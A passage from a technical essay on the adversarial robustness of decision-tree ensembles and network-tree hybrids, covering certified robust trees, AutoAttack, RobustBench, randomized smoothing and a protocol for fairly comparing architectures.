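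Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train against a guaranteed worst case. If fₜ(x) is the support that tree t gives to the correct answer, and δ is any permitted change, then

min over δ of Σₜ fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ [min over δ of fₜ(x + δ)].

The right-hand side is easy to compute because it treats each tree separately. It is pessimistic because one tree's worst case may need a pixel brighter while another's needs it darker, and an attacker can't do both. If the pessimistic total still favours the correct answer, the input is certified. Their algorithm chooses each new tree to reduce the loss calculated from this total.

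The resulting trees avoid the fragile thresholds described earlier. On MNIST's 2s and 6s, the thresholds in ordinary trees were often close to 0 or 1, while those in the robust trees were almost all between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of MNIST's pixels are fully black or fully white, and a change of up to 0.3 can't push such a pixel past a threshold in that range.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared several ways to train boosted trees and measured robust accuracy with an exact search:

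| Task | Budget | Ordinary training | Training on attacked examples | Chen and colleagues' method | Andriushchenko and Hein's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Speed limit 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
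| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |

Changing only the trees produced these large gains, and the exact search rules out gradient masking as an explanation. With no extractor, L in the bound is 1, and training has increased r.

They also compared their trees with the convolutional networks of the time that came with robustness guarantees. In the table, "certified" is the share of images that a method classified correctly and proved safe:

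| Data | Budget | Robust trees: ordinary / certified | Best network listed: ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.3% / 87.5% | 98.3% / 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 85.9% / 76.8% | 85.5% / 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.5% / 25.3% | 49.5% / 32.0% |

The trees did surprisingly well for models that look at individual pixels. Their win on clothing counts for less because the comparison has no clothing result for the network that won on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trees misclassified more than half of the ordinary images. The adversarially trained network that Shafahi and colleagues started with did much better at the same perturbation budget, though its 45.8% accuracy was measured under the PGD attack and is not a guaranteed minimum. Networks have improved since then.

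A feature extractor could fix robust trees' poor accuracy on photographs. If pixel changes of ε can move each feature by up to L·ε, the trees in a hybrid would need to withstand feature changes of that size. When ε is 8/255, every feature could change by 0.16 if L is 5, but only by 0.016 if L is 0.5. With features scaled from 0 to 1, having to withstand changes of 0.16 could rule out most useful splits. Chen and colleagues note that their method can allow for a different size of change in each feature, so the trees could rely more on the features that an attack moves least. None of these studies tried robust trees on a network's features.

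### Robust trees in 2025

Training robust trees has become much faster. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, which rates splits by their worst-case Gini impurity and fits trees about a hundred times faster than the best earlier method. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared it with other methods on six tabular datasets, using exact searches to measure robustness. On malware-prediction data, an ordinary forest scored 58% without an attack and 41% under attack. A GROOT forest scored 59% and 58% after about three seconds of training. Andriushchenko and Hein's method scored 60% in both cases but took more than seven minutes.

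The benefit varied. On the Adult census dataset, both the ordinary forest and GROOT scored 85% without an attack and 84% with one. The study tuned the ordinary models' settings for robustness, and this was sometimes enough to match the special training methods. It also warns that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the most common class. An identical score with and without an attack, like the 60% above, could come from a robust model or from one that always gives the same answer.

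### Retraining the forest on attacked images

As mentioned earlier, Ding and colleagues tried adversarial training on the AlexNet hybrid whose forest replaces only the last few layers. Their full results include its accuracy on ordinary images and the size of the attack's changes:

| Part trained on adversarial examples | Ordinary accuracy | Transfer success | Average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
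| None | 83.4% | 32.8% | 0.44 |
| Network, with Carlini-Wagner examples | 81.1% | 33.5% | 0.69 |
| Network, with PGD examples | 79.4% | 33.9% | 0.52 |
| Forest, with Carlini-Wagner examples | 83.2% | 16.2% | 0.44 |

Retraining the forest halved the attack's success rate, while retraining the network left it at 33%. This does not show that robust features are useless, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. When the network becomes harder to fool, the attack makes larger changes until it succeeds, and only then did Ding and colleagues try the image on the hybrid. The benefit of a more robust network would therefore appear mainly in the size of the changes, which grew by 57% after training on Carlini-Wagner examples and by 18% after training on PGD examples. With a fixed limit, some of those attacks would have failed.

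The forest's improvement is harder to dismiss, because the attacked network and the average change stayed the same. But the forest was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on. That attack's examples only just cross the network's decision boundary, so they tend to lie in a thin strip on the wrong side, and a forest can learn to give images in that strip their original class. An attacker who went further past the boundary would move the features in among those of ordinary images from the wrong class. The forest couldn't correct those examples without also misclassifying ordinary images.

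Evidence from other trees is mixed. In the exact tests above, training on attacked examples raised robust accuracy on 2s and 6s from 10.4% to 84.9%, so the approach can produce real robustness. But those trees were trained in every round on new attacks against the current ensemble, while Ding and colleagues' examples came from the network and didn't target the forest. The gains can also be specific to one kind of change. Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened trees resisted changes to a few pixels but became easier to evade under other norms. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the first trees in a boosted ensemble are never trained on the later attacks and remain weak points.

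The closest comparison is *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, which retrained random forests on examples from Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15 network traffic, the forest's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340. Under ZOO it rose by only 0.006, and under HopSkipJump it didn't change. On phishing pages, retraining made the forest slightly worse under all three attacks, including Square Attack.

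Ding and colleagues' gain would therefore probably shrink under an attack that pushes further past the boundary, and shrink even more under one that uses the retrained forest to guide each step. They could have checked the first possibility by rerunning the Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher confidence margin. Starting the forest earlier in AlexNet had lowered the transfer rate to 4.8%, a larger reduction than retraining achieved.

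## How to compare different architectures fairly

A neural network and a tree hybrid call for different attacks, and the choice of attack can decide which of them looks more robust. This can happen even between two networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same four attacks on 49 models from published defences. Two of these were CIFAR-10 networks tested at a budget of 0.031, one trained with TRADES and the other with a method that adjusts the position of the decision boundary:

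| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under one PGD attack | Under all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Boundary adjustment | 81.3% | 79.7% | 40.2% |

The second network is 24 points ahead under the PGD attack alone, but 13 points behind under all four attacks. That PGD attack follows the gradient of the usual training loss, and this gradient shrinks as a network grows more confident. The second network's gradient was so small that the computer rounded almost all of it to zero. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, every decision stayed the same but PGD began to work.

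Running one attack on every model therefore favours whichever model the attack suits least. PGD, for example, can't make any progress against a tree hybrid. Attacks that run on any model can also favour some models over others. Square Attack defeated the XGBoost models in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, but in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it left a face-recognition network with 88.8% accuracy, while a gradient attack with the same budget reduced accuracy to 0.9%.

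Choosing a separate attack for each model can be just as misleading, because one attack may be better tuned than another. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* used gradient attacks on its neural network and black-box attacks on its trees, and the network's score depended heavily on the step size. On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, the network's robustness index was 0.776 under PGD with ten steps of 0.005, and 0.674 with ten steps of 0.1. Ten steps of 0.005 can change a feature by at most 0.05, which is a sixth of the largest budget in the test, and even the study's default step of 0.01 allows only a third of that budget.

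### A protocol

A fair comparison fixes what the attacker wants and is allowed to do, and lets the method vary from model to model.

The perturbation budget has to apply to the image for both models. Features have no natural scale, so a budget of 0.03 on a hybrid's features isn't comparable to a budget of 0.03 on a network's pixels. The attacker should also have the same knowledge of both models and the same goal, preferably to cause any wrong answer. In a transfer test, the surrogate should be a third network, trained separately from both targets, so that the attack isn't white-box for either one.

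The models should also have similar accuracy on ordinary images. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and many defences trade one for the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of ordinary accuracy in 186 adversarially trained models. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of exactly the same design. A hybrid built on an ordinary network usually avoids this loss, so comparing only robust accuracy would hide one of its advantages. Researchers can train several versions of each model, from accurate to robust, and compare those with similar ordinary accuracy. A simpler option is to attack only images that both models classify correctly, although this leaves out many of the harder images.

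Researchers should then test each model with the strongest attacks suited to it, and count an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. For another network in Croce and Hein's tests, four attacks separately reduced accuracy to 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8%. The network classified only 26.9% of images correctly under all four, so other attacks succeeded on some images where the most effective one failed. Researchers can also try every adversarial example found for one model on all the others, which takes almost no extra computation and sometimes reveals a weakness that the direct attack missed.

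Query attacks need a stated limit on queries per image. Equal limits don't make the attacks equally strong, because a query to a forest often returns the same score as the last one and so gives the attacker little information. It is better to plot the success rate against the number of queries and continue until the curve flattens for both models. The same applies to gradient steps, although a flat curve may only mean that the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stopped improving after a few steps, even when other settings would have found better adversarial examples.

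Results at a single budget can also mislead. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports that under the SimBA attack with a budget of 0.1, the detection rate was 99.9% for the random forest and 99.3% for the CNN. At a budget of 0.5, the rates were 99.8% and 18.7%. Plotting accuracy against the budget ε shows how the gap changes and helps to check the attack. Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make a smaller change. Once the budget is large enough to erase the image, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below.

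Each attack also needs a control with random noise of the same size, like the one Nassiri and colleagues used. On the CIC-IDS2017 traffic data, their attack on TabICL beat noise by 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at 0.5, where noise alone fooled the model almost as often. In the study that used SimBA, by contrast, random changes at 0.5 left the CNN with 96.7% detection, while PGD left it with 22.0%. This control is especially useful for trees, since a jagged decision boundary could make them sensitive to noise as well as to attacks.

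Finally, researchers should repeat the whole experiment, including training, with new random seeds. The CNN's 18.7% under SimBA was an average over five runs that ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%. The number of test images also matters. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about six points either way with 250 images and about one point with 10,000.

### What an attack can prove

Attacks and certificates limit a model's true robust accuracy from opposite sides:

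certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Proving that a hybrid is more robust than a network requires a certified accuracy for the hybrid that is higher than the network's accuracy under attack. In the exact search on the intrusion detectors, the random forest met this requirement at a budget of 0.5, with a certified detection rate far above the CNN's rate under attack. A better attack on the CNN could only widen the gap. If both models' accuracies come only from attacks, a stronger attack on the leading model could reverse the order.

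A study that uses exact search to find evasions of the trees but only runs an attack on the network favors the network, because the attack can miss evasions that exist. A finding that the trees are harder to evade is still convincing, but if the network appears harder to evade, part of the gap may come from evasions the attack missed.

The robust accuracy of some networks can be measured almost as precisely. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a five-layer CNN with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. Its designers trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

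In principle, the exact program for trees could include a feature extractor too. Convolutions are weighted sums, so they fit into a linear program directly. The difficulty is the step that sets negative values to zero. If a unit's input u lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit h, its output a needs a variable q that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ u, a ≤ h·q, a ≤ u − l·(1 − q).

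These constraints force a to equal u when q is 1 and to equal 0 when q is 0. A layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 image, padded at the edges to keep its size, has 65,536 such units. The solver can drop q for any unit whose sign can't change within the budget, but it may have to consider both values of q for the rest, in every layer up to the forest. Exact search can be too slow even for large tree ensembles alone.

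A method that needs less compute works layer by layer to find the range each feature could reach within the budget, then searches the trees over those ranges. If no combination of feature values in those ranges changes the prediction, the image is certified. But the ranges don't reflect how features depend on each other, so they may include combinations that no image can produce. A failure to certify an image therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. The method works best with an extractor trained to keep the ranges narrow.

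### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change under any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

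R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The certificate holds because a small shift of the image can change the probability of any class under the noise only by a limited amount, whether the classifier is a network, a forest or a hybrid.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and a hybrid labels at least 90% of noisy copies "cat". All other classes together then get at most 10%, so R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 image, this also guarantees that the label stays "cat" if each pixel value changes by less than 0.0058. That is about 1.5 of the 255 colour levels, while the usual ℓ∞ test allows changes of up to eight levels.

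In practice, p_A has to be estimated from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise. More copies take longer, which matters for a slow forest, and more noise makes images harder to classify.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which returns the most common answer under noise, so a company that deploys the original classifier has no guarantee. In the three-tree example, the picture has features z = (0.62, 0.30), and lowering z₁ by 0.02 changes the forest's answer from "cat" to "dog". For simplicity, suppose the noise applies directly to the two features, with σ = 0.1. The forest then answers "cat" with probability 0.628, so the smoothed forest has a certified radius of 0.1 × 0.326, or about 0.033. It therefore still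 answers "cat" at z₁ = 0.60, where the original forest answers "dog".

For a hybrid, the noise has to be added to the pixels, because those are what the attacker changes. Researchers could smooth a network and a hybrid with the same σ, train both on noisy images and compare their certified accuracy. This would fairly test which makes the better smoothed classifier. It would be less informative about the unsmoothed versions, because averaging over noise removes many of the sudden jumps that distinguish trees from networks. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that certified defences, including smoothing, were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

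### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's four attacks form AutoAttack, now a standard test for image classifiers. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget, halve the step when progress stalls, and resume from the best image found so far. The first version follows the usual training loss. The second follows a loss that confident networks can't flatten:

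−(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The next attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine target classes. The last is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run, and each attack after the first runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

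Without tuning for individual models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than ten points for 13 of them. But any one of its attacks can fail badly. On one network, the PGD attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while the version with the other loss reduced it to zero. Random search is also useful against networks that have gradients. Square Attack, which uses it, found more errors than any of the gradient attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models.

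AutoAttack would lose most of its strength on a tree hybrid because three of its four attacks need a gradient. It would in effect measure the hybrid's accuracy under a single run of Square Attack, which might be much too high. For example, AutoAttack left one k-Winners-Take-All network, whose scores stay roughly level between jumps, with 18.5% accuracy, but using 30 random restarts of Square Attack instead of one reduced this to 7.4%.

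Classifiers with random components need a different version of AutoAttack. It averages 20 gradients for each PGD step, leaves out FAB, and makes Square Attack keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. One defence had 26.3% robust accuracy under this version, compared with the 52.8% its inventors had reported.

### RobustBench and the network to beat

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any lower accuracy that another attack finds. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Tree hybrids don't qualify for entry, because a classifier must generally have nonzero gradients. It must also give the same output every time and reach that output without running an optimisation procedure.

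Croce and colleagues explained that query attacks are weaker than gradient attacks, and that BPDA is hard to standardise because each defence needs its own substitute gradient. They also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients. They said they would lift the leaderboard's restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared. So a hybrid's absence from the leaderboard doesn't show that it is weak, but it does leave its designers without a standard score to cite.

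The highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 73.71%, from a very large adversarially trained network that classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, reports that this is still the state of the art, so it is the figure a hybrid currently has to beat. Training the network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The survey cites a projection that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Few teams could afford to train such a network, but they can download many of the leaderboard's models and use them as feature extractors.

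Several entries on the leaderboard resemble a hybrid in that their designers took a robust network and changed how it processes features. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the features after training. Another entry adds a block that treats the features as the starting point of a differential equation. Both seemed to improve on the original networks until someone attacked them in a way that took the change into account:

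| Original network | Change | Original's robust accuracy | Changed model, AutoAttack | Changed model, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The stronger attack was PGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack plus adversarial examples transferred from the original network for the differential-equation block. All three gains disappeared under these attacks. These models have gradients, and AutoAttack's automatic warning flagged neither MeanSparse entry as unreliable. Because a forest has no gradients, putting one on top of a robust network would hinder standard attacks far more, so a gain of a few points under AutoAttack would be very weak evidence of added robustness. Bunzel's benchmark records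 only AutoAttack results and still lists the first MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%.

### Testing the attack itself

If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be broken. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is a sign of gradient masking. A tree hybrid has no useful gradients, so researchers need other checks.

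Researchers can check the attack's own record for signs of failure, such as a gradient of zero, a loss that is still falling when the attack stops, or an image that fools the surrogate but not the real model. Some attacks also find an adversarial example partway through but, because of a simple programming mistake, return a later image that the model classifies correctly. For a hybrid attacked with BPDA, researchers should compare the substitute's loss with the forest's actual votes at every step. If the loss keeps improving but the votes don't change, the substitute approximates the trees poorly.

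The binarization test gives the attack a problem known to have a solution. Researchers keep the feature extractor and train a new two-class decision layer for a single image. One class contains random variations close to the original image, and the other contains a few chosen points at the edge of the perturbation budget. Researchers then confirm that the new layer separates the two classes, which guarantees that an adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

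For a hybrid, the new decision layer should be a forest of the same size and depth as the one under test, so that its output is flat in the same way. Researchers should also try random noise, because if noise finds the planted class as often as the attack does, the problem is too easy to be informative. Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack finds every adversarial example, since real ones may be harder to reach than the planted ones.

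### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is probably one reason nobody seems to have published a thorough one against a tree hybrid. AI agents could change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another, stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

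Those results date from March 2025, and AI agents have become much better programmers since then. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents attacking language models had invented methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and argued that every new defence should face this kind of automated search. Agents could also make comparisons fairer, because researchers can give the same agent the same computing time for a forest and a network, whereas they can't easily check whether a human expert worked equally hard on both. An agent might be more skilled at gradient attacks, which are far more common in published code, so the tests described above would still be necessary.

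### An experiment that could settle the question

The most informative experiment would vary the feature extractor and the decision layer separately, to distinguish the effect of the features from the effect of the trees. Researchers would train two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary images and one with adversarial training, and freeze both. They would then fit four decision layers to each network's features: a linear layer, a random forest, boosted trees, and trees trained to resist changes to their inputs.

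The comparison would use AutoAttack on the linear versions. On the tree versions, it would use BPDA with the real trees in the forward pass, Square Attack with many restarts, and an attack that steers the features towards another class. It would also test every adversarial example found for one model on the other seven. The perturbation budget would range from zero to well beyond 8/255, with at least five training runs for each combination.

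Ding and colleagues' most resistant hybrids took their features from the middle of the network, so the experiment should include a middle layer as well as a late one. A linear layer on middle features would probably be too inaccurate for a fair comparison. There, the baseline should be the network's own remaining layers, retrained on the frozen features with the same images as the trees. The table shows what each combination could reveal:

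| Decision layer | On ordinary features | On adversarially trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, or the network's remaining layers | The undefended baseline, which should fall to about 0% at 8/255 | The baseline that a useful tree layer has to beat |
| Random forest | Accuracy well above the baseline under every attack would suggest that trees add robustness of their own | A gain would suggest that trees add to the features' robustness, and a loss that their splits rely on fragile features |
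| Boosted trees | A clear difference from the forest would show that the type of ensemble matters | The same comparison, on features that move less under attack |
| Robust trees | A gain over ordinary trees would show that robust training helps even when the features move a lot | A gain over both the baseline and ordinary trees would be the best evidence for a hybrid |
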